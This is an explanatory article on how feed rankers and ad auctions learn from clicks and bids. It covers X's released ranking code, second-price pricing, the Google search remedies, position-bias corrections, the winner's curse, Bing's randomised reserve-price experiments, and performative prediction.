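# How online ranking and auction systems adapt to user feedback, and whether that makes them agents

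## How rankings and ad auctions learn from clicks and bids

Online ranking and auction systems are software that selects and orders the posts, videos, search results and advertisements a person sees on a website or app. Social media feeds, search engines and advertising markets all use them. Each system contains a ranker, which learns to score candidate items and orders them by score. The company that runs the system, called the operator, trains the ranker on engagement: clicks, replies, likes, viewing time and any other recorded action the operator wants to predict or increase. For ads, the score also depends on advertisers' bids.

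Users can respond only to what the ranker shows them, so the responses that train next month's ranker depend on this month's choices. Researchers have asked how this feedback loop affects the data and the people in it. They have also asked whether a system that keeps adjusting its choices to the responses it gets is an "agent", roughly something that acts in pursuit of goals. The answers to both questions depend on what adjusts, to which signal, and how fast.

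### Once round the loop

X, formerly Twitter, offers an unusually open view of such a system. It released code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), and updated the release in May. In the accompanying notes, X (2026) describes what happens when a user opens the feed.

The system first looks up the user's recent engagement and the accounts the user follows, then retrieves candidate posts. A component called Thunder fetches recent posts from followed accounts, and another called Phoenix searches everyone else's posts with two neural networks. One network turns the user's history into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for each post. Phoenix keeps the posts whose vectors have the largest dot product with the user's; the dot product serves as a measure of how close a post is to the user's past behaviour. Filters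 then remove duplicates, old posts, posts containing muted keywords, posts by blocked authors and posts the user has already seen.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, then estimates the probability of each of fifteen actions for each remaining post. These actions include liking, replying, following the author, muting, blocking and reporting. The network's input is the user's history and one candidate post at a time, so a post's predictions do not depend on the other candidates.

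A formula then combines the predictions:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X's notes show that welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones have negative weights, but they don't give the values. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* has since listed weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 8 for a follow and −234 for a report. These figures are second-hand and may change. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* said of the company's 2023 code release that platforms often change such weights.

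Still, the reported values show how the formula behaves. A post with a 10% predicted chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A more argumentative post with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 and ranks higher. If there is also a predicted 1-in-2,000 chance that the viewer will report the argumentative post, its score falls by 0.117 to 0.053, and it ranks below the first post. The weights multiply predictions for one viewer, not counts of what other people did, so they don't mean that one report cancels 468 likes.

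After a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, the system sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, runs a last check for spam and violent content, and shows the feed. X's notes describe the process up to about this point. In the usual design, the operator then logs what each user saw and did, and engineers train the next model on that log. Click logs give a biased picture of what users would choose because they contain no responses to items that nobody saw.

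*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, doubted that publishing part of the code would bring clarity, partly because the role of Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI, was unclear. According to X's notes, the ranker is a transformer ported from the open Grok-1 code and adapted for recommendation, which partly clarifies Grok's role. Outsiders can study the released code, but without the production weights and logs they cannot reproduce anyone's feed.

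In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, outlined two changes to its algorithm. One is a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will spend on a post. The other, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* explains, works earlier, at retrieval, and looks for posts that people read to the end. X already predicted whether a user would dwell on a post, so the ranking change improves an existing prediction. The retrieval change may matter more than it sounds, because a post that isn't retrieved is never scored and collects no responses for a later model to learn from. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* cautions that X has disclosed neither how far the rollout has gone nor how much weight the new models carry relative to likes and replies.

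### Prediction, bandits and reinforcement learning

"Learning from clicks" covers at least three procedures, and they differ in what they give the system credit for.

Supervised prediction is the simplest method. Each past showing is a training example, with the user and item as input and the user's response as the correct answer. If the model predicted a click with probability *p*, a common penalty is −log *p* when the user clicked and −log(1 − *p*) when the user did not. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the average penalty small, which happens when the predictions match the click frequencies in the log. This gives a good estimate of the click-through rate (CTR), the share of showings that lead to a click. The penalty depends only on the immediate response to each showing, not on what the user does later, so this kind of learner is called myopic. To choose items, the system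 applies a scoring formula to the predictions and sorts the results. The predictions, formula and sort together make up the policy, the rule that turns what the system observes into a selection of items.

A bandit learner (named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine) sometimes shows items that do not currently rate best, in order to learn how users respond. This is called exploration. Without it, a ranker that only predicts clicks and always shows the item with the best record can discard a better one. For example, if an established item has 50 clicks from 1,000 showings, or 5%, and a new item has none from 10, the ranker will drop the new item. But an item with a true rate of 6% would go ten showings without a click about 54% of the time (0.94 to the tenth power), and once it was dropped, the ranker would collect no more data to correct the mistake. The simplest way to explore is to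 pick an item at random in, say, one showing out of twenty. A more efficient method, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible click-through rate for each item based on its record so far and shows the item with the highest draw. Barely tested items have a wide range of plausible rates, so they sometimes get the highest draw, while well-tested poor items almost never do.

Reinforcement learning extends the horizon. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time,

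E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ],

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later ones. What the system shows now can change the user's situation, and with it every later reward. Imagine a misleading headline that earns 0.10 clicks today but annoys people, so that tomorrow's visit yields only 0.04. An honest headline earns 0.08 on both days. A myopic learner prefers the misleading one. With γ = 0.9 the totals are 0.136 and 0.152, and the honest headline wins. The same arithmetic would also reward a policy that made users easier to please tomorrow by changing what they like, and that possibility accounts for much of the worry about long-horizon recommenders.

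X's published scoring looks like supervised prediction, in which the model predicts responses to the post at hand and the predictions are added up using fixed weights. Long-run aims can still influence the ranking through staff, who choose the weights and watch long-run numbers. When critics attacked the January release, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said that new users were spending more time on the service, according to Social Media Today. If a company keeps the weight changes that raise such a figure and reverses the others, then the company and its software together optimise over months, even though the model itself is myopic. Anyone asking whether "the system" pursues a long-run goal therefore has to specify whether they mean the model alone or the company and its software together.

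### The ad auction

Ad systems use bids as well as clicks. Many advertisers pay only when someone clicks, but the operator has to choose which ad to show before it knows whether anyone will. To compare two ads, it multiplies each bid by the ad's predicted click-through rate (CTR), which gives the money it can expect from showing that ad.

Say that ad A bids $2.00 a click and the model predicts a CTR of 1%. A thousand showings should bring 10 clicks, worth $20. Ad B bids only $0.50, but the model predicts 5%, so a thousand showings should bring 50 clicks, worth $25. B wins. In a second-price auction the winner does not pay its own bid. It pays the lowest bid that would still have matched the runner-up, here $20 ÷ 50 clicks, or $0.40 a click. In general,

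price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's predicted CTR) ÷ winner's predicted CTR.

Under this rule, B's bid decides whether B wins but not what B then pays, so lowering the bid from $0.50 to $0.45 saves nothing, and lowering it below $0.40 loses the slot. Overbidding does not help either. If A raised its bid to $2.60, it would win with $26 per thousand but owe $25 ÷ 10 = $2.50 for each click, which is worth only $2.00 to it. Bidding one's true value is therefore the best strategy in the narrow case where there is one slot, the auction is taken alone, and today's bid does not affect tomorrow's prices. Operators often sell several slots on a page at once, and if each winner pays just enough to beat the ad below, an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding less than its value.

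The predicted CTR matters as much as the bids in this example. If the model had predicted 4.5% for B, B would still have won but would have paid about $0.44 a click. At 3.9%, B would have lost. A small error in a learned estimate can therefore change which ad appears and what the advertiser pays, and only the winning ad is shown and can get the clicks that might correct the error. The operator can also change prices by setting a reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. A reserve of $22 per thousand showings would raise B's price to $0.44 a click without any change in the bids. Advertisers may also use an autobidder, a program that bids in many auctions under a budget or a return target, in which case both sides of the auction adapt at the same time.

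Predictions like the two percentages in the example can depend on several models, as Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed in an October 2026 account of its ad system. According to AdExchanger, which interviewed Meta vice president Matt Steiner, the company has tens of millions of ads it could show when someone opens an app. A retrieval system called Andromeda cuts these to a shortlist, and a ranking model that uses more computation picks the winner. Meta uses a very large model called GEM, which does not pick ads itself, to train the smaller models that do.

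New ads are the hard case because they have no engagement history. Meta's latest addition, GenRecs, uses language models to describe each ad by attributes such as brand, colour and style, so that Meta can apply what it has learned from similar ads to a new one. Steiner conceded that this shortens the learning phase without removing it: "You still have to learn." Meta still has to show people a new ad and see how they respond, which is exploration whether or not its engineers use a formal bandit method.

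Meta says that ranking improvements brought 8.3% more clicks and 15.7% more conversions (purchases and similar outcomes) on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. AdExchanger's report on these claims gives no comparison group, so they are weak evidence of how much users or advertisers gained.

### How often the model changes

Operators also differ in how often they update the model. Some freeze its parameters when training ends. Others periodically retrain it on recent logs and replace the old version. Still others update it continuously, adjusting the parameters after every small batch of responses, perhaps within minutes. Continuous updates help with breaking news and new ads, but they also mean that a burst of fake clicks can change the ranking before anyone notices.

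A model with frozen parameters can still adapt to a user if its input includes the user's recent activity. According to Social Media Today, X's ranker takes as input the last 128 posts the user engaged with. Someone who spends an evening liking cycling posts will probably see more of them the next morning, even if the model's parameters haven't changed. Frequent updates also don't lengthen a model's horizon. A click predictor that updates every minute still isn't rewarded for what a user does next week.

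The best public evidence on retraining comes from the antitrust case *United States v. Google*. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In the *Memorandum Opinion* on remedies (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), he repeated his earlier finding that user data improves search quality at every stage of the process. The data include which link users click, how long they hover over it, and how quickly they return from the page.

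Witnesses described Navboost as a memorisation system, "just a giant table" that aggregates queries and the clicks on their results. Google builds it from 13 months of user data, an amount that Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. Glue extends this record to everything else on the results page, such as maps and images. RankEmbed is a deep-learning ranker that uses quality scores from human raters and part of 70 days of search logs. It needed a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used, gave better results, and helped most with rare queries. Google has to retrain RankEmbed's successor, RankEmbedBERT, to keep up with fresh data.

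So feedback can shape a ranking through simple counting as well as through a neural network. The raters are people whom Google asks to judge results, and their scores give RankEmbed a source of correction other than users' clicks. The court also found that Google considered using click-and-query data to pre-train its Gemini language models but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost.

The court regarded Google's volume of user data as partly a result of its illegal contracts, so it ordered Google to share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice. Google does not have to share the models themselves or its ads data. It must also publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions, so that it cannot raise prices by "secretly fine-tuning" them. The reserve-price arithmetic above shows that a small adjustment could be enough to raise prices.

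Both sides have appealed. The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), Google had not yet had to hand over any data in May, because the technical committee overseeing the order had not settled licence terms or privacy safeguards. In its brief, as MacRumors summarizes it, Google disputes how it won its users but does not deny that their clicks improve its ranking. According to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026), the government asked the appeals court in July to uphold the monopoly finding and to reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing search-ad revenue with Apple and others. On November 23, Perlman (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that the court had scheduled oral argument for January.

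### The model, the data and the people

Suppose a feed's click-through rate rises from 5% to 6% in a month. Engineers may have retrained the model, so that the same user with the same history now gets different posts. Or the data may have changed without any change to the model, because a new retrieval stage lets in other posts or because heavy users log in more often and account for more of the log. Or people may have changed their behavior. Readers may have come to like what the feed kept showing them, writers may have learned which headlines spread, and advertisers may have revised their bids.

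An operator can separate these causes with experiments, though not from the CTR alone. It can keep the old model running for a randomly chosen group of users. If their CTR also reaches 6%, retraining was not the cause. It can also show one fixed set of posts, in random order, to comparable users at the start and end of the month. Neither the model nor the supply of posts can affect that comparison, so if the responses differ by more than chance would explain, the users have changed. The feed may not have caused that change, since an election or a holiday could also change users. To find out, the operator has to assign people different feeds at random and measure how the people differ afterwards.

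## Why click logs misrepresent what users would choose

A click log gives a distorted record of what people want, even when neither the model nor the users change. The ranker puts items it already scores higher where nearly everyone looks, and others where few people do. Click counts therefore partly measure the ranker's earlier rankings.

### Position bias

Users can click a result only if they see it, and they see results near the top of a page more often than results further down. Researchers call the resulting distortion position bias. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, use a simple model of it:

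P(click) = P(user examines the slot) × P(item is relevant to the user).

The first factor depends only on the slot, and the second depends only on the user and the item. "Relevant" here means only that this user would click the item after looking at it, so a misleading headline can be highly relevant.

Suppose every user examines slot 1 and a quarter of users examine slot 4. Item A, in slot 1, is relevant to 20% of users and gets 200 clicks from 1,000 showings. Item B, in slot 4, is relevant to 40% of users and gets 100 clicks from 1,000 showings. A ranker trained on the raw counts would score A twice as high as B, even though B is relevant to twice as many users.

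One older remedy is to treat a click as a sign that the user prefers the clicked item to the skipped items above it. These inferred preferences are fairly accurate, but they always favor a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one, and a click on the top item yields no comparison. Joachims and colleagues note that rankers trained this way tend to reverse the existing order.

Their own remedy is inverse propensity weighting, which divides each click by the probability that the user examined the slot (the propensity). Slot 4 has a propensity of 0.25, so each click there counts as 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 clicks. B's 100 clicks become 400 and A's 200 stay at 200, which gives the true relevances of 40% for B and 20% for A.

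The reason it works takes one line. Let *p* be the slot's examination probability, and let *r* be 1 if the item is relevant to this user and 0 if it isn't. A click occurs with probability *p* × *r* and counts as 1/*p*, so the expected count is

(*p* × *r*) × (1/*p*) = *r*.

To judge a new ranker from an old log, Joachims and colleagues take each logged click, look up the rank the new ranker would give the clicked item, divide that rank by the propensity *p*, and add up the results. On average the total equals the sum of the ranks of all relevant items, including those that users overlooked, and a lower total is better. The sum leaves out showings without a click, which is convenient because a missing click may mean that the user rejected the item or never saw it. The proof assumes that the propensities are correct and that *p* is above zero for every relevant item.

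Operators can't see which slots users examine, so they have to estimate *p*. The cleanest way is to swap items between slots at random. The slots then hold equally good items on average, so any difference in CTR comes from position. If slot 1 gets 8% and slot 4 gets 2%, users examine slot 4 a quarter as often. The ratio is enough, because multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change which ranker comes out best. Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) point out that randomising a small fraction of search traffic suffices, though the users in that fraction get worse results. *CaliCausalRank* (2026), a method for ranking ads, sets the fraction at 1% of showings, but its experiments add artificial position bias to the data instead of measuring real position bias.

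Using a single *p* for each slot also treats every user as average, an assumption that *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) identifies in the existing corrections. Suppose half of users are patient and examine the fourth slot 40% of the time, while the other half are hurried and examine it 10% of the time. The average is 25%, so every click there still counts as four. If an item is relevant to 40% of patient users, its estimated relevance among them is 64% (0.4 × 0.4 × 4). An equally good item for hurried users gets an estimate of only 16%, so the correction would favor items that patient users like.

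### What large weights do to the estimate

If an item that is again relevant to 40% of users sits in a slot that only 1% examine, a thousand showings bring four clicks on average. Each click counts as 100, so the estimate is right on average, but the number of clicks has a standard deviation of about two. Two clicks would give an estimate of 20%, and six would give 60%. The same number of showings in slot 4 gives an estimate with a standard deviation of only about 4 percentage points.

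Clipping limits this noise by capping the weights. With a cap of 20, the four clicks count as 80 and the estimate is 8%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, which is steadier but far too low. The tradeoff between noise and bias is usually better across a whole log than in this one slot, because a few very large weights can cause most of the noise while applying to only a small share of the clicks.

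In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, a study of Bing's ad system, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) drop cases with excessive weights. They found that setting the threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the data gave consistent results. *CaliCausalRank* instead divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights, so an unusually large weight raises both the numerator and the denominator. Bottou and colleagues had warned that this kind of normalisation can give wrong answers where the log covers some situations poorly.

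A doubly robust estimator brings in a predictive model and uses the weights only to correct it:

estimate = average prediction + average of [weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)].

Suppose a click model predicts that a different page layout would have earned 300 clicks per 1,000 pages. On the logged pages that had that layout, users clicked more than the model predicted, and the gap after weighting is 20 clicks per 1,000. Adding this gap to the prediction gives an estimate of 320. The weights multiply only the prediction errors, so they magnify little noise when the model is accurate.

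The estimate is called "doubly robust" because it is unbiased if either the weights or the model is right. When the weights are right, a poor model only makes the estimate less precise. Wrong weights add no bias to a correct model because its errors average zero. An analyst who also clips the weights relies on the model wherever weights are clipped, and accepts any bias the model has there in exchange for less noise.

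### Tests on real search logs

Much of the evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks, where the researcher chooses how users behave. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) acknowledges that its simulated data come from exactly the model that its learner assumes, which should give that learner an advantage. A test on real users is less likely to favor a method by accident. Joachims and colleagues ran one on a working search engine and reported a substantial improvement.

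The largest public test bed is a set of logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, released for a competition in 2023. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, 2024) re-examined the standard corrections on these logs. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks, but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The choice of training loss and input features made a much larger difference. This is a setback for the corrections, though expert labels are an imperfect measure too, because experts, unlike the users who click, have to guess what the person who typed the query wanted.

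The logs themselves may be part of the problem. A popular industrial design, the two-tower model, uses one network to estimate an item's relevance and another to estimate the effect of its position. Earlier studies had found that such models rank worse when a better ranker collected their training data. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) suggests this may happen because the two effects cannot be separated when the ranker never moves items between positions. If item A always appears first and gets 20% clicks while item B always appears second and gets 10%, B may be as relevant as A but half as visible, or as visible but half as relevant, and more data collected in the same order would not show which.

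The longer version of *Unidentified and Confounded?* adds that the old ranker can also distort two-tower models whose assumed form is wrong, even when the two effects are separable in principle. It proposes a weighting scheme that reduces this distortion. If this diagnosis is right, operators who want usable logs have to keep some exploration running, however good their ranker becomes.

*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) corrects for position bias without estimating propensities. It first models how the system ranked the items and keeps the residuals, the part of each placement that the model could not explain. It then feeds the residuals into a click model to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. The method depends on some unexplained variation in placement, so a log with a perfectly predictable order would give it little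 to use. The paper reports better rankings than existing corrections on benchmark and real industrial data. According to *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026), a summary of the same line of research, the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems has accepted the work for 2026.

Engineers choose between versions of a ranker by testing them on clicks held back from training, but position bias affects those clicks too. Tuning on them can select the worse ranker, so the method in that research corrects them first.

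Even data cleaning can introduce a selection effect, a distortion caused by how the remaining cases were chosen. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) trained its models on 485,342 Baidu sessions, after dropping those with fewer than ten results or no click in the top ten. The rule is practical, but it removes sessions in which people looked through the first page and found nothing worth clicking.

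### The winner's curse

Ad auctions add a selection effect. An auction picks the ad with the highest score, and an ad can score high because the model overestimates its CTR. Winning ads are therefore more likely than losing ads to have overestimated CTRs, even if the model's estimate for each ad is unbiased. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Suppose ten ads have equal bids and a true click-through rate (CTR) of 2%, and the model's errors in predicting that rate are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Because the bids are equal, the ad with the highest predicted CTR wins. The largest of ten errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner's predicted CTR averages 2% + 1.54 × 0.5, or about 2.8%. The operator therefore expects about 28 clicks from a thousand showings but gets 20 on average.

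Prediction error also lowers the price the winner pays. The runner-up's error averages one standard deviation, which puts its prediction at about 2.5%. Under the second-price rule, the winner pays the runner-up's bid times 2.5 ÷ 2.8, or about 90% of that bid. With accurate predictions, the ten ads would tie and the winner would pay the full bid.

Suzumura and Abe (2022), in *An Analysis of Selection Bias Issue for Online Advertising*, worked this out for the auctions of Yahoo Japan, their employer. They prove that if the ads' scores are independent, an ad's expected score is at least as high given that it ranked first as given that it ranked second, and so on down the ranking. The prediction errors for the winner and the runner-up therefore don't cancel in the price. Since the size of the discount depends on everyone's bids, they conjecture that bidding one's true value is no longer the best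 strategy.

In their simulation, two ads with equal bids and a true CTR of 5% are ranked on 5,000 past showings each, and the winner pays 93.4% of the correct price on average. With 20,000 showings each, the winner pays 96.6%, and if the second ad's true CTR is 4%, the discount practically disappears because luck seldom decides the winner. The winner's curse is worst when the ads are closely matched and have few past showings.

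Suzumura and Abe then ran a four-week live test and analysed the second half. The system gave a small share of page requests a randomly chosen ad, so that there was a comparison group the auction had not selected. They divided predicted clicks by actual clicks separately for auction winners and random ads. The winners' ratio was 25% higher with a simple predictor that used each ad's own click record, and 16% higher with a machine-learning model trained on all ads together. When an ad's own record is short, such a model can draw on similar ads, as Meta's GenRecs does.

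The paper calls this a drastic reduction, but almost two thirds of the excess remained. The two models also differed in ways other than their exposure to the curse, and those differences may explain part of the improvement. In the machine-learning group, the value of the clicks, measured by advertisers' bids, was 4.3% higher and advertisers' costs were 5.9% higher. Advertisers got more value overall but slightly less per unit of money, as would happen if an accidental discount shrank.

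Two proposals from 2026 deal with the same curse in A/B tests, where a company tries several versions of a product on random groups and launches the one that did best. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, written at Meta, pull each estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on its noise:

corrected effect = [*v* ÷ (*v* + σ²)] × observed effect,

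where σ is the standard error of the observed effect and *v* is the assumed spread of true effects. Older methods use one *v* for all experiments. This one sets *v* = (observed effect² + τ) ÷ 4, with τ estimated from past experiments, so that large effects shrink proportionally less. With σ and τ both equal to 1, an observed gain of 2 points becomes 1.1 and a gain of 10 points becomes 9.6. Fixed shrinkage with *v* = 1 would halve both. The paper reports less bias and more reliable uncertainty ranges than rival methods, in simulations and on Meta's own experiments.

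The same idea applies to ads if the estimates shrink towards the average CTR instead of zero. If true CTRs varied as much as the prediction errors do, a predicted CTR of 2.8% among ads averaging 2% would become 2.4%. The estimate for a new ad with few showings is noisier and would shrink further. But Mudd and colleagues say that shrinkage alone is not enough when a company tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successes. An ad that enters thousands of auctions and is shown only when it wins looks similar to that case, so an operator would have to check the method before using it to set click prices.

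Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Valuing Winners* that the right correction depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. Suppose the chosen ad has a predicted CTR of 2.6% and a true CTR of 1.9%, while the best ad available has a true CTR of 2.2%. The prediction is 0.7 percentage points above the chosen ad's true CTR and 0.4 points above the best ad's. The 0.3-point difference is the regret, the loss from choosing the wrong ad.

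No method in the simulations did best on every measure. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, gave the least biased estimates when the options were nearly equal. When the options differed widely, the uncorrected estimate did best. It also had the lowest regret, since splitting the data leaves less for finding the winner. Removing bias usually adds noise, which can leave a company unsure whether the winner is worth launching. This suggests that in an auction, the best prediction for choosing an ad may differ from the best prediction for setting its price.

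### Counterfactual estimates on Bing

Engineers often want to know what a change to the system would do before they build it. A controlled experiment answers this most directly, but Bottou and colleagues write that one typically takes a couple of months and requires fully implementing the change. Existing logs are quicker to consult but can mislead, and the group's study of Bing begins with an example.

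The engineers were considering whether the click model for the second ad on a page should account for the predicted click-through rate (CTR) of the ad above it. They compared how often users clicked the second ad on 2,000 pages where the top ad's predicted CTR was below 15% and on 2,000 pages where it was higher.

| Top ad's predicted CTR | Second ad's CTR, all pages | Pages where the second ad's predicted CTR was low | Pages where it was high |
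|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, a strong top ad seems to increase clicks on the ad below it, but within each of the other two columns it seems to reduce them. This is probably because some searches come from people who want to buy something and who click more on every ad. Their intention to buy raises both the top ad's prediction and the second ad's clicks. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can make two things correlate even when neither affects the other. Splitting the pages by the second ad's prediction removes much of the influence of this intention.

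With these sample sizes, all three gaps are small enough to be chance, so the table is better evidence of how easily a comparison can reverse than of how ads affect each other. Adding the new signal would probably make the click model more accurate, but Bottou and colleagues expected it to lose clicks and money, because lower click predictions for second ads on commercial searches would push some of those ads below the reserve price and into the less visible sidebar. A confounder that nobody had thought of could also reverse the conclusion again.

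To address this, Bing randomized the reserve prices in its live system, which decide which ads appear in the prominent "mainline" position and which go to the sidebar. For five weeks, on a slice of traffic totaling 22 million result pages, it multiplied the mainline reserves by a random number drawn separately for each page. The numbers averaged 1, and 95% of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. Because chance alone set the multiplier, no property of the user or the query could have affected both the multiplier and the clicks.

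The log can then answer questions about settings that Bing never used. Each page gets a weight:

weight = probability of its multiplier under the proposed setting ÷ probability under the actual one.

A weighted average over logged pages estimates the clicks or revenue Bing would have recorded if reserve prices had been 18% lower. A page whose reserve prices were randomly multiplied by 0.8 counts as about 1.2 pages, and one with a multiplier of 1.5 counts as about 0.3. Dividing a click by the probability that the user looked at the result follows the same logic.

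Bottou and colleagues checked the method by running a second slice of traffic with reserves actually set about 18% lower. The measured numbers of ads, clicks and revenue per page closely matched the estimates. This is strong evidence, since the estimates came from different pages and could have been wrong. The randomisation slightly increased the number of mainline ads compared with an ordinary slice, but made no statistically significant difference to clicks or revenue. The estimates were much less certain for reserves outside the range that the random multipliers had covered.

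They extended that range by using the fact that users see the ads but not the scores or reserves behind them. Multipliers that would have produced the same set of ads would therefore have produced the same clicks. Weighting each page by the probability of its set of ads, instead of the probability of its exact multiplier, gave accurate estimates for a much wider range of reserves from the same data.

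A further experiment, with 12 million pages over four weeks, also randomised an exponent α in the score, bid × (predicted CTR)^α. An exponent below 1 makes the score depend less on the predictions. With α = 0.5, a predicted CTR of 2.8% contributes 1.18 times as much to the score as one of 2%, instead of 1.4 times, so an ad with an overestimated CTR gains less from the error. The team used the log to look for the exponents and reserves that would give advertisers the most value without raising the average number of mainline ads. A simulation with the click model would have been easier but unreliable, because the exponent exists to compensate for that model's errors.

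### Items never shown and tastes that have changed

Weighting the logged clicks cannot recover responses to items that nobody saw. Their examination probability is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search* (2018) calls this gap presentation bias and separates it from position bias among the items shown. Only exploration can fill the gap. Without exploration, repeated retraining can exclude these items permanently.

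Bottou and colleagues show how to bound what click logs leave unknown. Suppose that 30% of the pages a new system would produce are of a kind that the old one never or hardly ever produced, and that a page gets at most one click. If the well-covered 70% contribute 0.20 clicks per page to the overall average, the new system's true average is between 0.20 and 0.50. More data of the same kind would make both bounds more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. To narrow the gap, the operator has to randomise over a wider range.

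The estimates also cover only how a different system would have performed with the users, queries and advertisers of the period when the log was made. Bottou and colleagues explicitly assume that outside influences on the system follow a fixed pattern. They assigned individual page views to the test at random, regardless of who was looking, to keep users from reacting to the changed reserves. The match between estimate and measurement is therefore no evidence of how people would behave after months of seeing more ads, or of how advertisers would revise their bids.

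Analysts can allow for regular variation, such as the daily rise and fall in clicks, which on Bing was much larger than the difference between two versions of the ad system. A lasting change in taste is harder to allow for. If 40% of users would have clicked an item in March but only 25% would in June, a perfectly corrected March log still gives an estimate of 40%, and a larger March log only increases confidence in that estimate. Detecting the drop requires new responses from current users.

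## What happens when a model retrains on behaviour it influenced

A ranker that retrains on its own logs can settle on a wrong answer and go on collecting data that seem to confirm it. This is called lock-in, and it can happen even if users never change. Suppose two new items both have a true CTR of 10%, and the ranker shows each of them ten times. By luck, the first gets two clicks and the second gets none. The ranker now estimates 20% for the first and 0% for the second, so it shows only the first. The first item's estimate falls towards 10% with more showings but never reaches zero, so a ranker that never explores will never show the second item again.

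Luck of this kind is common, since two such items have different click counts about 69% of the time after ten showings each. More cautious estimates don't fix the problem. If the ranker credits every new item with one imaginary click from ten imaginary showings, the first item's estimate is 15% and the second's is 5%. The first item's estimate then drifts down towards 10% and almost certainly stays above the second's.

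Viewers lose nothing in this example because the items are equally good, but the second item's creator loses an audience. If the second item's true click rate were 12%, viewers would lose too. An engineer who checked the ranker's predictions would find nothing wrong, because the ranker predicts about 10% for the item it shows and viewers click on it about 10% of the time.

### Stable points and optimal points

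In the lock-in example, the ranker's choices affect which responses enter the log but not how users respond. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in a survey that recommendations can work the same way. If a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which brings clicks.

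The theory starts with a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once the operator deploys a model with those parameters. Retraining collects data from D(θ), finds the parameters that fit those data best, deploys them, and repeats. Two kinds of solution matter:

- A stable point θₛ minimises Loss(θ, D(θₛ)). It is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same parameters.
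- An optimal point θₒ minimises Loss(θ, D(θ)). Each candidate faces the data that its own deployment would produce, and θₒ has the lowest loss.

Suppose a feed places an item higher when its predicted CTR is higher, so that the actual CTR is 0.02 plus half the prediction. If each retraining sets the new estimate to the CTR just observed, then

next estimate = 0.02 + 0.5 × current estimate.

Starting from zero, the model's successive estimates are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.035, and they converge to 0.04. They also converge to 0.04 when the starting estimate is 0.10, passing through 0.07, 0.055 and 0.0475. The estimate is stable at 0.04 because a prediction of 4% produces a click-through rate (CTR) of 4%.

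The optimal point differs from the stable point. If each showing is scored by its squared error, with a click counting as 1 and no click as 0, the average error at the stable point is 0.0384. If the model predicted zero, the item would get a poor position and a CTR of 2%, and the average error would be 0.02, the lowest possible. The prediction of zero is wrong, but it keeps clicks rare, which keeps the error low. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, so the operator and the users may not prefer the result.

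In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias moves towards whatever the model predicts. The optimal model exaggerates the bias, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of reducing error "steering", as distinct from learning. Plain retraining does not optimise for steering, because each round fits the model to the latest data without accounting for the model's effect on that data.

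### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

If the parameters move by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most the sensitivity ε times that distance. The distribution's movement is measured in earth mover's distance, the least average distance the data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best fit, and β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change.

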